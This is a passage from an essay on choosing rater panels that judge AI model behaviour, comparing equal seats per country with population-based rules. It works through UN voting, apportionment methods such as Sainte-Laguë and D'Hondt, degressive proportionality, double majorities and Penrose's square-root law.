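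People harmed by a model they never use may be the hardest to include. An employer might use one to reject job applicants, or a chatbot might spread a false accusation. If a problem affects one person in a thousand, a random panel of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected.

An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly that panels chosen by lottery treat people as detached individuals, whereas real publics form when people with a stake in a problem organise around it. One such public formed around the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. They took a decade to reach a compromise that most of those involved could accept. Few developers would wait that long, and organised groups don't always speak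 for everyone who shares their problem.

One remedy is to reserve seats, and another is to hold a lottery with unequal chances. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one person's claim is a third as strong as another's, an organiser can't give them a third of a seat, but can give them a third of the other person's chance of getting one.

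### Which rule each ground favours

The table includes the extension and evidence roles because they can justify a seat without giving anyone authority.

| Ground for a seat | Rule it favours | Whom it serves worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | None of the four; the developer selects raters who judge as it does | Everyone with different values |
| Knowledge of a fact or a harm | Stratified quotas for expertise or experience | People without that knowledge |
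| Evidence of a community's views | Seats in proportion to groups within that community | Very small groups |
| Equality of states | Equal-state rule | People in large countries |
| Equality of persons | Population rule, with an equal chance for each person in a lottery | People in small countries who are often outvoted |
| Being affected | Stratified quotas or extra weight for those with most at stake | People who can't easily show their stake |
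| Being a user or customer | Seats in proportion to use, or individual settings | Non-users who bear the costs |

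## What happens if every country gets the same number of seats?

The General Assembly of the United Nations (UN) has used an equal-state rule since its first session in 1946. Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each of the 193 current members one vote. Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 9,400 people, has the same vote as India, with almost 1.5 billion. If a developer copied this rule for a panel of raters, the two countries would get the same number of seats.

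### One vote for each government

The UN Charter's first chapter bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members. No state legally ranks above another, so none has a better claim to a vote. Large powers could accept equal votes in the General Assembly in 1945 partly because they gave up little power by doing so. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The main exceptions are its decisions on the UN's budget and how much each member pays toward it. Five of the large powers also received a veto in the Security Council, which can issue binding orders.

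Article 9 lets each member send up to five representatives, but they share a single vote. Each government decides its country's vote by whatever means it likes, and the Assembly then counts the countries' votes. A country whose people are split 51 to 49 therefore counts as much as one whose people all agree.

"Important questions", such as the budget or the admission of new members, need two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Other questions need a simple majority.

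### How few people can carry a vote

The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg calculated that 129 UN members with as little as 8% of the world's people could pass an important question, and 65 members with under 1% could block one (Oughton, *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg's Transforming the United Nations System*). The 129 paid only 1.271% of the UN budget.

Two-thirds of 193 is 128.67, so if every member votes, a proposal needs 129 votes and 65 votes against will stop it. The table adds up the populations of the smallest members, using 2026 figures from Worldometer's *Population by country* and the world total of 8.3 billion from INED's *All countries*. Both sources use UN projections.

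| Aim | Votes needed | Fewest people behind them | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an important question | 129 | 727 million | 8.8% |
| Pass any other question | 97 | 285 million | 3.4% |
| Block an important question | 65 | 78 million | 0.94% |

Schwartzberg's result still holds to within about a percentage point. The 129 smallest members have about half as many people as India, and the 97 smallest have fewer than the United States. The 64 largest members, with about 91% of the world's population, could not block an important question on their own. Schwartzberg (2017), in *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, put the thresholds for passing and blocking such a question at 128 and 64 members, but each is one vote too low when everyone votes.

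If each of the 97 governments followed a bare majority of its own people, the winning side could in principle represent even fewer people, about 1.7% of humanity.

These are worst cases, and in practice countries don't form coalitions by size. The smallest 65 members include Iceland, Eritrea, Qatar and Fiji, which have little in common except being small. In a 2026 debate on AI, Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries with both very large and very small members.

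The arithmetic helps explain why the Assembly has so little power. Schwartzberg, who favors weighted voting, is not surprised that an assembly with such lopsided votes can't pass binding laws and that governments ignore its resolutions. A developer that promised to obey an equal-state panel would give it more power than UN members have given the Assembly on most subjects.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

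The Assembly has also created a body with a much weaker version of the rule. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two may have the same nationality, and at most two the same affiliation. The nationality cap limits how many seats large countries can hold, but it doesn't guarantee small countries any. The Secretary-General proposes the members based on expertise and on geographic and gender balance.

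More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, and the 40 chosen come from all five UN regions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. India has one, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 47,000 people. The 156 UN members not on the list have none.

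Nationality also doesn't reliably show where someone lives. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the Nigerian member, Rita Orji, as a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and a related forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Inquirer Plus reported that the United States also complained about "the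 nontransparent way" the panel was chosen.

A balanced spread of nationalities did not resolve the doubts of the United States or Ukraine. The United States already had as many seats as any other country, so a different division would probably not have satisfied it. Ukraine's reservations concerned only the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

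The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The United Nations states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". In Coyne's terms, its members have an evidence role. They do not decide how AI models should behave or judge which of two chatbot answers is better, so the panel is a precedent for spreading expert seats across countries, but not for voting on values.

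### Five raters from every country

Suppose a developer recruits five raters from each UN member. That makes 965 seats, close to the size of OpenAI's survey. If everyone in a country has the same chance of selection, a resident of Tuvalu has a chance of 5 in 9,362, or about 1 in 1,900. A resident of India has a chance of about 1 in 295 million. The ratio between them is:

(5 / 9,362) ÷ (5 / 1,476,625,576) = 1,476,625,576 / 9,362 ≈ 157,725

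On average, one resident of Tuvalu has nearly 158,000 times the influence of one resident of India. Recruiting 50 people per country instead of five would not change this ratio. The figure is approximate, because a hundred people moving away from Tuvalu would raise it by about 1%.

| Country | Inhabitants per seat | Seats under the equal-state rule | Seats under a population rule |
|---|---|---|---|
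| Tuvalu | 1,900 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Iceland | 80,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Chile | 4.0 million | 5 | 2.3 |
| United States | 70 million | 5 | 41 |
| India | 295 million | 5 | 173 |

Yemen, with 43 million people, would get about five seats whether seats were divided equally among countries or by population. The 36 more populous countries would get fewer seats under equal division than under division by population, and the 156 less populous ones would get more.

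Unlike delegates, raters do not take voting instructions from a government. India's five raters may disagree with one another, and a pooled count keeps all five judgments. The 97 smallest countries would still hold a majority of the seats, but they could win as a bloc only if almost all of their 485 raters agreed.

A two-stage count would repeat the Assembly's problems and add a new one, because five people are too few to reflect a country's views reliably. If 60% of a country's residents prefer answer A, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will still prefer answer B about 32% of the time. The risk is nearly the same in Tuvalu as in India, because it depends on how many people the developer asks and hardly at all on the country's population.

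### Whom equal seats protect and whom they miss

If the 965 seats followed population exactly, 92 of the 193 members would be due less than one seat each. Equal seats guarantee that each of these countries is represented. A rater from Tuvalu might notice that a model gets local land customs wrong, which 173 raters from India would be unlikely to spot. But a country's five raters supply only about 0.5% of the judgments, so they will rarely change a pooled result. They can report the mistake only if the developer asks about such things or lets raters raise them.

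Small states together have much more power than their share of the population would give them. The smallest 65 hold 325 seats, a third of the panel, though their combined population is smaller than Germany's.

Giving every country the same number of seats protects small cultures only if they have their own state. At five seats per country, Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino together get 20 seats for about 196,000 people, though their official languages are all also spoken in neighboring countries. Indonesia gets five seats for 288 million people and hundreds of languages.

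Large minorities in large countries do worst. Muslims made up about 14% of India's population in its 2011 census, which would be roughly 200 million people today, enough to rank among the ten largest countries. If India's five seats were filled at random, there would be a 47% chance that none went to a Muslim. A quota could reserve one seat for a Muslim, but any quotas for language, caste, region and sex would have to fit within the same five seats.

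Peoples without a UN seat may get no panel seats of their own. Taiwan has 23 million people, more than each of 133 UN members, but is not a member. Palestine, with 5.7 million, is an observer without a vote. A developer could add both to its list, but it would then be deciding for itself which territories count as countries. Adding territories would not help the Kurds, who number 30 million or more by most estimates and live mainly in Türkiye, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Those four countries would have 20 seats in total, and Kurds might fill two or three of them.

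I think the strongest reason to give every country the same number of seats is to hear from places a developer would otherwise overlook. That doesn't require equal influence, since a developer can recruit the same number of people from each country and then weight their judgments by population.

### Equal seats per region

The UN has a coarser way to spread places, using five regional groups of member states. These groups exist to distribute seats on UN bodies equitably, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The table compares each group's share of seats under three rules with its share of the scientific panel, based on the membership in the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*.

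| Regional group | Members | Population | Equal seats per country | Equal seats per region | Population rule | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 1,583 million | 28% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 4,725 million | 28% | 20% | 57% | 25% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 328 million | 12% | 20% | 4% | 7.5% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 667 million | 17% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
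| Western Europe and others | 29 | 951 million | 15% | 20% | 12% | 37.5% |

Eastern Europe gains most from equal seats per region, compared with either equal seats per country or a population rule. Asia-Pacific loses most compared with a population rule, falling from 57% of the seats to 20%. Compared with equal seats per country, Asia-Pacific and Africa each fall from 28% to 20%. Africa's 20% happens to be close to its share of the world's population. On the scientific panel, the Western group has more seats than any of the three rules would give it, perhaps because members were also selected for established expertise in AI.

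With 965 seats, each region gets 193 and must divide them among its countries. If it divides them equally, India and Tuvalu still get the same number, between three and four each, and the ratio of 157,725 to 1 does not change. If it divides them by population, residents of the two countries have equal influence, because both belong to the Asia-Pacific group. India then gets about 60 seats and Tuvalu almost certainly gets none.

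The inequality is then between regions. A resident of Eastern Europe has about 14 times the influence of a resident of Asia-Pacific. Russia gets about 84 seats, more than India, which has ten times as many people.

Those borders matter a great deal, and the UN drew them for elections, not to separate cultures. Australia and Israel are in the Western group. The United States formally belongs to no group but counts as Western in elections. Türkiye takes part in both the Western and Asia-Pacific groups but also counts as Western in elections. If regions divide their seats by population, Türkiye gets about 18 seats as a Western country and three or four as an Asian one.

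## What happens if seats follow population?

A population rule aims to give a resident of Tuvalu and a resident of India the same influence. No panel can do this exactly, because nobody can fill a fraction of a seat. On a panel of 100, India's population entitles it to 17.89 seats and Tuvalu's to about 0.0001. These are their exact shares:

exact share = total seats × country's population / population of all countries

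Seats would match population shares exactly only if every share were a whole number of seats. In practice, someone has to round the shares so that the seats still add up to the right total. Much of the theory on how to do this comes from the United States, where the Constitution ties each state's seats in the House of Representatives to its population. *Fairness in Apportionment* (Young, 2004) describes two centuries of argument there, often over a single seat.

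### Nine seats for three countries

Suppose three invented countries share nine seats. Ash has 52.4 million people, Birch 33.6 million and Cedar 4.0 million. That makes 90 million, or 10 million per seat, so the exact shares are 5.24, 3.36 and 0.40 seats. Ordinary rounding gives 5, 3 and 0, which leaves one seat empty. Three common methods each give that seat to a different country.

The method of largest remainders, which Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1792, first gives each country the whole part of its share, which is 5, 3 and 0 seats here. It then gives any spare seats to the countries with the largest fractions. Cedar's fraction of 0.40 is larger than Birch's 0.36 and Ash's 0.24, so Cedar gets the spare seat and the result is 5, 3 and 1.

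The D'Hondt method, known in the United States as Jefferson's method, divides every population by the same number and drops the fractions. The organiser adjusts the divisor until the total is right. A divisor of 10 million gives 5, 3 and 0 seats, which is one too few. Lowering it to 8.7 million gives 6.02, 3.86 and 0.46, which round down to 6, 3 and 0.

The Sainte-Laguë method, also called Webster's method, also uses a common divisor but rounds each result to the nearest whole number. A divisor of 10 million again fills only eight seats. A divisor of 9.55 million gives 5.49, 3.52 and 0.42, which round to 5, 4 and 0.

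| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 5.24 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Largest remainders | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D'Hondt | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Each method is the best by some measure, as Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, explain. Largest remainders keeps the seats as close as possible to the exact shares. D'Hondt keeps the best-represented country's seats per person as low as possible. Sainte-Laguë minimises the following error, added up over all countries:

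population × (seats per person − average seats per person)²

This measure treats people rather than countries as the units that deserve equal shares, so it best fits the argument for a population rule. But Balinski and Young consider the choice of measure largely arbitrary and prefer to judge methods by how they behave.

D'Hondt's main fault is that it favours large countries. If half a seat is dropped, a country entitled to 40.5 seats loses about 1% of its representation, while a country entitled to 1.5 loses a third. Young reports that across five American apportionments between 1791 and 1830, Delaware's exact shares added up to 8.5 seats and it received 6, while New York's added up to 123.6 and it received 128.

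### When the panel grows or populations change

Under the quota rule, every country must get its exact share rounded down or up. Mathematicians call the exact share a "quota", which is unrelated to stratified quotas. Ash must therefore get 5 or 6 seats, and all three results above satisfy the rule.

Largest remainders always satisfies it, but can take away a seat when the panel grows. If the panel grows to ten seats, the exact shares rise to 5.82, 3.73 and 0.44, and the two spare seats go to Ash and Birch. The result is 6, 4 and 0, so Cedar loses its only seat. This is called the Alabama paradox. The chief clerk of the US Census Office found it after the 1880 census, when Alabama would have had 8 seats in a House of 299 but 7 in a House of 300. It can't happen under D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë, because a larger panel needs a smaller divisor, and a smaller divisor never reduces anyone's seats.

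Changes in population can cause a similar problem, called the population paradox. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) gives an example from 1900. Virginia was growing faster than Maine, but a year's growth would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine under largest remainders.

The Balinski-Young theorem states that no method can always satisfy the quota rule and avoid the population paradox. Balinski and Young prove it with an example much like this one, in which four countries share seven seats and the total population stays at 70 million.

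| Country | Population before | Exact share | Population after | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.10 million | 5.010 | 39.90 million | 3.990 |
| Second | 6.67 million | 0.667 | 19.95 million | 1.995 |
| Third | 6.66 million | 0.666 | 5.05 million | 0.505 |
| Fourth | 6.57 million | 0.657 | 5.10 million | 0.510 |

Before the change, the quota rule gives the first country at least five seats. At most two remain for the other three countries, so the smallest of them, the fourth, gets none. Afterwards the first country can have at most four seats and the second at most two. At least one seat is left, and it goes to the fourth country, which is now larger than the third. The first country therefore loses a seat and the fourth gains one, even though the fourth's population shrank more, by 22% compared with 20%.

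This argument assumes that a smaller country never gets more seats than a larger one. Gölz and colleagues proved the theorem without that assumption for five countries, and Varshney (2026) did so for four in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*. With three countries, Sainte-Laguë satisfies both conditions. Varshney's proof compares panels of different sizes, so it leaves open the case of four countries and a fixed number of seats.

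A developer that resizes its panel but keeps the same population figures can still satisfy the quota rule without any country losing a seat when the panel grows. Balinski and Young describe a method that does this by handing out seats one at a time in D'Hondt's order of priority, skipping any country that the next seat would push above its rounded-up share. *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) notes that mathematicians have since characterised all the methods with these two properties.

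A developer that also updates its population figures has to risk either giving a country a seat too many or moving a seat from a growing country to a shrinking one. Balinski and Young proved that, under a few basic conditions, only methods with a common divisor respond consistently to changing populations. I'd choose one of these, Sainte-Laguë, for a panel that a developer renews every year or two. The developer can easily correct for an extra seat by weighting the judgments of that country's members, but it would be hard to explain to a growing country why it had lost a seat.

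Repeating a panel creates another problem that none of these methods solves. As Gölz and colleagues point out, a country with an exact share of 1.5 seats may get one seat every time, and so receive only two thirds of its due. The organiser could carry the missing fraction forward to the next panel or round at random, which a later section covers.

### Panels of 100 and 1,000 seats

The table shows how the Sainte-Laguë method divides seats among the 193 UN members, based on Worldometer's 2026 populations. The divisor is about 75.6 million people for 100 seats and 8.19 million for 1,000.

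| Country | Exact share of 100 | Seats | Exact share of 1,000 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.9 | 20 | 178.9 | 180 |
| China | 17.1 | 19 | 171.2 | 173 |
| United States | 4.2 | 5 | 42.3 | 43 |
| Indonesia | 3.5 | 4 | 34.9 | 35 |
| Pakistan | 3.1 | 3 | 31.4 | 32 |
| Nigeria | 2.9 | 3 | 29.4 | 30 |
| Brazil | 2.6 | 3 | 25.9 | 26 |

The panel of 100 leaves 151 countries without a seat. These are the countries with fewer than about 37.8 million people, which is half the divisor. Together they have 1.37 billion people, nearly as many as China. On the panel of 1,000, the cut-off falls to about 4.1 million, and 67 countries with 86 million people in total get no seat. Tuvalu would get a seat of its own only on a panel of about 440,000.

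India's and China's seat allocations break the quota rule on both panels. Balinski and Young found that Sainte-Laguë almost never broke the rule in simulations of the US House, but they assumed that no state was due less than half a seat. On a world panel of 100, 156 countries are due less than that. Together they are due 19 seats but get 5, and the other 14 go to larger countries. For the same reason, the American evidence that Sainte-Laguë treats large and small states evenly does not apply to a small world panel.

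The other two methods give quite different panels of 100. Largest remainders gives India 18 seats and China 17, and leaves out 145 countries. D'Hondt gives them 26 and 24, and leaves out 167. Huntington-Hill, the House's current method, can't produce a panel of 100 because it gives every country at least one seat.

The last of the 100 seats goes to Poland, which has about 119,000 more people than Uzbekistan. Poland's population is shrinking and Uzbekistan's is growing, so at the rates Worldometer lists, the seat would pass to Uzbekistan in about six weeks. A developer should therefore set the date of its population figures before anyone calculates the seats.

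### Grouping small countries

Small countries that would round down to zero seats can share one. None of the seven Central American countries gets a seat on the panel of 100, but together they have 54 million people, enough for one. On the panel of 1,000 they have seven seats between them, and grouping them would not change that total.

Some groups are too small to get a seat even on the larger panel. Eleven Pacific island members, from Fiji down to Tuvalu, together have 2.8 million people and would get none of the 1,000 seats. If they joined Papua New Guinea, which would get one seat alone, the group would get two.

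Grouping also affects the largest countries. Suppose the organiser of a 100-seat panel puts all 156 members smaller than Yemen into one group. The group gets 18 seats instead of the 5 its members won separately. India falls from 20 seats to 17, and China falls from 19 to 16, one fewer than the quota rule requires. The small countries' fractions of a seat add up within the group, while several countries outside it, such as Yemen and Afghanistan, are still rounded up from little more than half a seat to one.

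The organiser still has to decide who fills the group's seats. At least 138 of the 156 countries will have nobody on any one panel. Seats could rotate among the countries, or a lottery could give every resident of the group the same chance. Under the lottery, people in Tuvalu would gain a very small chance of serving.

### Which people to count

So far every resident has counted, including babies and people who have never been online. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution considered several other bases, and Young notes that counting voters, people of voting age or adult citizens would have been just as reasonable. Some delegates wanted to count taxes instead.

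The table shows how four bases would change the shares of three countries and sub-Saharan Africa. The resident figures come from Worldometer and INED, with Sudan counted as part of North Africa. The figures for adults and internet users are illustrative and use rounded, assumed rates. The assumed adult share of the population is 80% in China, 70% in India, 78% in the United States, 52% in sub-Saharan Africa and 70% worldwide. The assumed rate of internet use is 80% in China, 65% in India, 95% in the United States, 40% in sub-Saharan Africa and 75% worldwide.

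| Base | China | India | United States | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 17.0% | 17.8% | 4.2% | 15.7% |
| Adults (illustrative) | 19% | 18% | 5% | 12% |
| Internet users (illustrative) | 18% | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| Residents outside China | 0% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 18.9% |

Sub-Saharan Africa would lose the most if seats were based on adults or internet users instead of total population. The median age is 18.3 in Nigeria and 15.9 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so counting only adults would leave out about half the population in both. Counting only internet users would cut the region's seats from about 157 in 1,000 to about 84. The assumed rates of internet use would have to be badly wrong to reverse that loss.

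The last row is a first step towards counting the users of a product such as Claude, which isn't available in China. A full count of users would also favour countries where more people use the product. User numbers could change much faster than census figures, for instance when a developer cuts its prices or enters a new market.

Counting people who can't serve also causes a problem, because other people fill their seats. The US Constitution originally counted three fifths of enslaved people, who could not vote, and so gave extra seats to the states that enslaved them. A panel that counts all Indians but recruits only online gives offline Indians' seats to Indians with internet access. I think the number of residents is still the best basis for allocating seats on a panel meant to treat people equally, provided the developer makes a real effort to recruit people who are offline. Otherwise,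 the population figures make the panel look more inclusive than it is.

### Do a few large countries dominate?

Minorities in large countries gain the most when seats follow population. If every country has five seats, India's Muslims could easily get none. On a panel of 1,000 with seats allocated by population, India would have 180, and Muslims could expect about 25 of them if members were chosen at random.

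The usual objection is that a few countries would run the panel. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would hold 57 seats on a 100-seat panel, or 519 on a 1,000-seat panel. People elsewhere might see little point in taking part.

Those seven countries also contain 51% of the people in UN member states, and their panel members needn't vote as blocs. If India's 180 members split 60% to 40%, one side leads by only 36 votes in a pooled count of 1,000. Even if every member from India and China agreed, they would need 148 more votes for a majority. On most questions about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether to encourage someone to take a job abroad, opinion within each country is probably divided enough to prevent bloc voting.

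Allocating seats by population fails when a question divides people by nationality. Suppose the panel judges two descriptions of the Kashmir dispute, and all the Indian members prefer one while all the Pakistani members prefer the other. India has 180 votes and Pakistan has 32, so Pakistan's preferred description would need support from about 60% of the other members to win. A developer could use a two-stage count for such questions, or degressive proportionality, which gives large countries more seats than small ones but fewer per inhabitant.

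## Which rules lie between equal states and equal people?

Giving every country equal seats gives a resident of Tuvalu far more weight than a resident of India, while allocating seats by population leaves Tuvalu with none on any panel of practical size. Most of the rules in between come from plans to reform the UN or from the European Union (EU), whose large and small members have argued over votes for decades.

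### Averaging population, money and membership

Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed a replacement for the General Assembly's equal votes. Each country's weight would be the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the country's share of the population of all UN members, C is its share of the UN budget, and M is its share of the membership, which is now 1/193 (0.518%) for every country. Schwartzberg chose the terms to represent democracy, economic strength and the sovereign equality of nations, respectively.

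The table applies the formula to budget shares for 2025–2027 from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) and to 2026 populations, mainly from Worldometer's *Most populous countries*.

| Country | P | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| United States | 4.2% | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| India | 17.9% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
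| Brazil | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| Bangladesh | 2.2% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.17% |

In 2004 Schwartzberg put China's weight at 7.7% and Japan's at 7.3%. China's weight has since risen by more than half and Japan's has fallen by more than half, almost entirely because their shares of the budget changed.

Of the 191 members at the time, 158 smaller states would have lost voting weight, and their combined share would have dropped from 83% to 38%. In return, the Assembly would have gained the power to make binding decisions in some fields. Schwartzberg reasoned that these states would be better off with 38% of the votes in an Assembly with real power than with 83% in a powerless one. A developer whose panel only gives advice can't offer binding power in return for a smaller share of the votes.

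The budget term is the hardest to defend. It gives an American almost six times the weight of an Indian, and only part of that gap reflects the size of the two economies. The UN discounts the dues of countries with low average incomes, and it caps the dues of the least developed countries at 0.01% of the budget. Under Schwartzberg's formula, this relief would also reduce poor countries' votes. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) would use the size of each economy instead. *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly* calculates such a version with 2017 data, measuring each economy by the average of its output at market prices and its output adjusted for local prices. India's economic term is then 5.4%, and its weight is 7.9%, just below the American 8.3%.

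An AI developer has no member states paying dues. The nearest equivalent is what customers in each country spend on the model, and using that would again favour rich countries. Without the budget term, the formula becomes (P + M) / 2, which divides half the weight equally among countries and half by population. India then gets 9.2%, the United States 2.4% and Tuvalu 0.26%.

### A base for every country, the rest by population

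EU law requires degressive proportionality in the European Parliament. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes this as an agreement by populous states to accept fewer seats than their share of the population would give them, so that less populous states can have more. No state gets fewer than 6 seats or more than 96. Based on 2011 populations, Malta, the smallest state, had one seat for every 69,000 people, while Germany had one for every 852,000.

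In 2007 Parliament defined the principle by two conditions. A smaller state must never have more seats than a larger one, and each member from a larger state must represent more people than each member from a smaller state. Rounding to whole seats can make the two conflict. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats*, imagine a parliament for Greece, Belgium, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary, which each had 10 to 11.3 million people. With 105 seats, each gets 21. A 106th seat has to go to Greece, the largest, but then each Greek member represents about 514,000 people and each Belgian member about 516,000, which breaks the second condition.

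Grimmett and colleagues met in Cambridge at Parliament's request to find a formula that would end the bargaining over seats. They recommended applying the second condition before rounding, and proposed what they called the Cambridge Compromise:

1. Give every country a base of 5 seats.
2. Divide each country's population by a common divisor and add the result to the base.
3. Round up, so that every country has at least 6 seats.
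4. Cut any result above 96 to 96.
5. Adjust the divisor until the seats add up to the size of the parliament.

Plus calculates in *Democratic dilemmas* that, with a divisor of one million, a country of 10 million people gets 15 seats. A country of one million gets 6, so the larger country has ten times the people but two and a half times the seats.

Mathematicians were still proposing permanent formulas in 2024. Der (europäische) Föderalist (2024) describes one called the Power Compromise. It gives each of the 27 states four base seats and divides the other 612 of the 720 seats according to adjusted populations, which further reduce the advantage of large states.

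A world panel can't copy the EU's numbers. On a 1,000-seat panel, five base seats for each of 193 countries would use 965 seats, leaving only 35 to allocate by population. One base seat each would use 193, or 19%, close to the 18% that the Cambridge Compromise set aside in a 751-seat parliament. Before rounding, India would then get 145 seats, the United States 35 and Tuvalu one. The UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* mentions degressive models for a proposed UN parliamentary assembly that give India between 2.8% and 9% of the seats, less than the 14.5% it would get here. The assembly's delegates would vote as individuals, as panel members do in a pooled count.

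A developer should fix the base as a percentage of the panel, because a fixed number of seats becomes a smaller share as the panel grows. Many international banks give each member some "basic votes" and distribute the rest by financial contribution. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, report that basic votes made up 11.15% of the total at the International Monetary Fund in 1946 but only about 2% by the time they wrote, because contributions grew while the number of basic votes per member stayed the same. Similarly, a panel that kept one base seat per country while growing from 1,000 seats to 10,000 would shrink its base from 19% to 2%.

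If countries vote as blocs, an equal base of votes can hurt the members it is meant to help. In O'Neill and Peleg's example, five members have 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The smallest member can pass a proposal with the largest, since together they have 52. Dividing a quarter of the votes equally changes the totals to 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest member gains two votes but can no longer turn any losing side into a winning one. Such cases are rare in large groups, and they don't arise when panel members vote individually.

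### Passing two counts at once

A double majority requires a proposal to satisfy both principles, equal states and equal people. O'Neill and Peleg favour a version called voting by count and account. Each member votes once, and the organisers tally the votes both by number of members and by weight. A proposal needs more than half of each total.

The method comes from a dispute in seventeenth-century Moravia. A Jewish congregation in Kremsier was electing a *shamash*, a synagogue official, and 40 of its 45 members supported one candidate. The other five were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the community's dues. By custom, the winner needed a majority of both people and money. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal refused to abolish the custom, but he observed that part of the official's salary came from a fund with contributions per person, to which ordinary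 members had given more than their usual share. By his calculation, counting this fund gave the popular candidate a majority of the money too, so the candidate met both requirements.

Reformers have often suggested a similar double count for the General Assembly. *Selective Weighted Voting in the UN General Assembly* (1966) traces the idea to a 1942 book by Oscar Newfang and to John Foster Dulles, later the US Secretary of State. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes the Binding Triad, which Richard Hudson of the Center for War/Peace Studies promoted for years. Under Hudson's plan, a resolution would need support from enough states, and those states together would need to have enough people and pay enough of the UN budget. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) contains a version with two main tests: support from two-thirds of the members voting, and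 from states with at least half of the world's population.

This second test would stop the smallest members from passing a resolution on an important question on their own, but the 65 smallest could still block one. The seven largest could now block one too, because more than half of the world's people live in them.

The thresholds determine how much harder it becomes to pass anything. O'Neill and Peleg tested two simple majorities on UN voting records and found them only slightly more conservative than a single majority. The Council of the EU, where one minister votes for each member state, has higher thresholds and requires 55% of the states, with 65% of the population. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, calculated that only about 13% of all possible combinations of votes would meet both conditions. According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting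 system, optimal threshold and π*, medium-sized countries lose influence under this rule because the largest states gain from the count of people and the smallest from the count of states.

If an AI panel rejects a clause on how to discuss religious conversion, the model will still answer questions about conversion, using the developer's existing default. A stricter double majority leaves that default in place more often. The rule is also unsuitable for choosing between two answers. In the first section's panel of 34, 33 and 33 seats, answer A won among people and answer B won among countries, so neither would pass.

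### Penrose's square-root law

Seats by population don't treat people equally when each country votes as a bloc. Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example with three countries. A majority of people in Malta say yes, Italy splits 30 million to 29 million in favour, and all 43 million people in Spain say no. If Italy's minister votes with the weight of 59 million people, the proposal wins because Italy's 29 million opponents are counted as supporters. In total, some 30 million people supported the proposal and 72 million opposed it.

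Lionel Penrose worked out a correction in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. His argument starts with one voter in a country of N voters. Everyone votes yes or no independently, with a 50% chance of each, and the majority determines the country's vote. For simplicity N is odd, so N = 2j + 1. The voter decides the outcome only if the other 2j people split exactly j to j. The probability of that is:

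(2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)^(2j)

The fraction is the number of ways to divide 2j people into two equal camps, and the last term is the probability of any one pattern of votes. In a country of five voters, the other four split evenly in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, so the chance of an even split is 37.5%.

For large numbers, Stirling's formula replaces each factorial n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. The large powers cancel, which leaves 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of N:

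probability of being decisive ≈ √(2 / (πN))

For a voter, this chance is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million and about 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. Quadrupling the population therefore halves the chance instead of quartering it.

The country's vote must then decide the international result. A person's total influence is therefore:

chance of deciding the country's vote × chance that the country's vote decides the result

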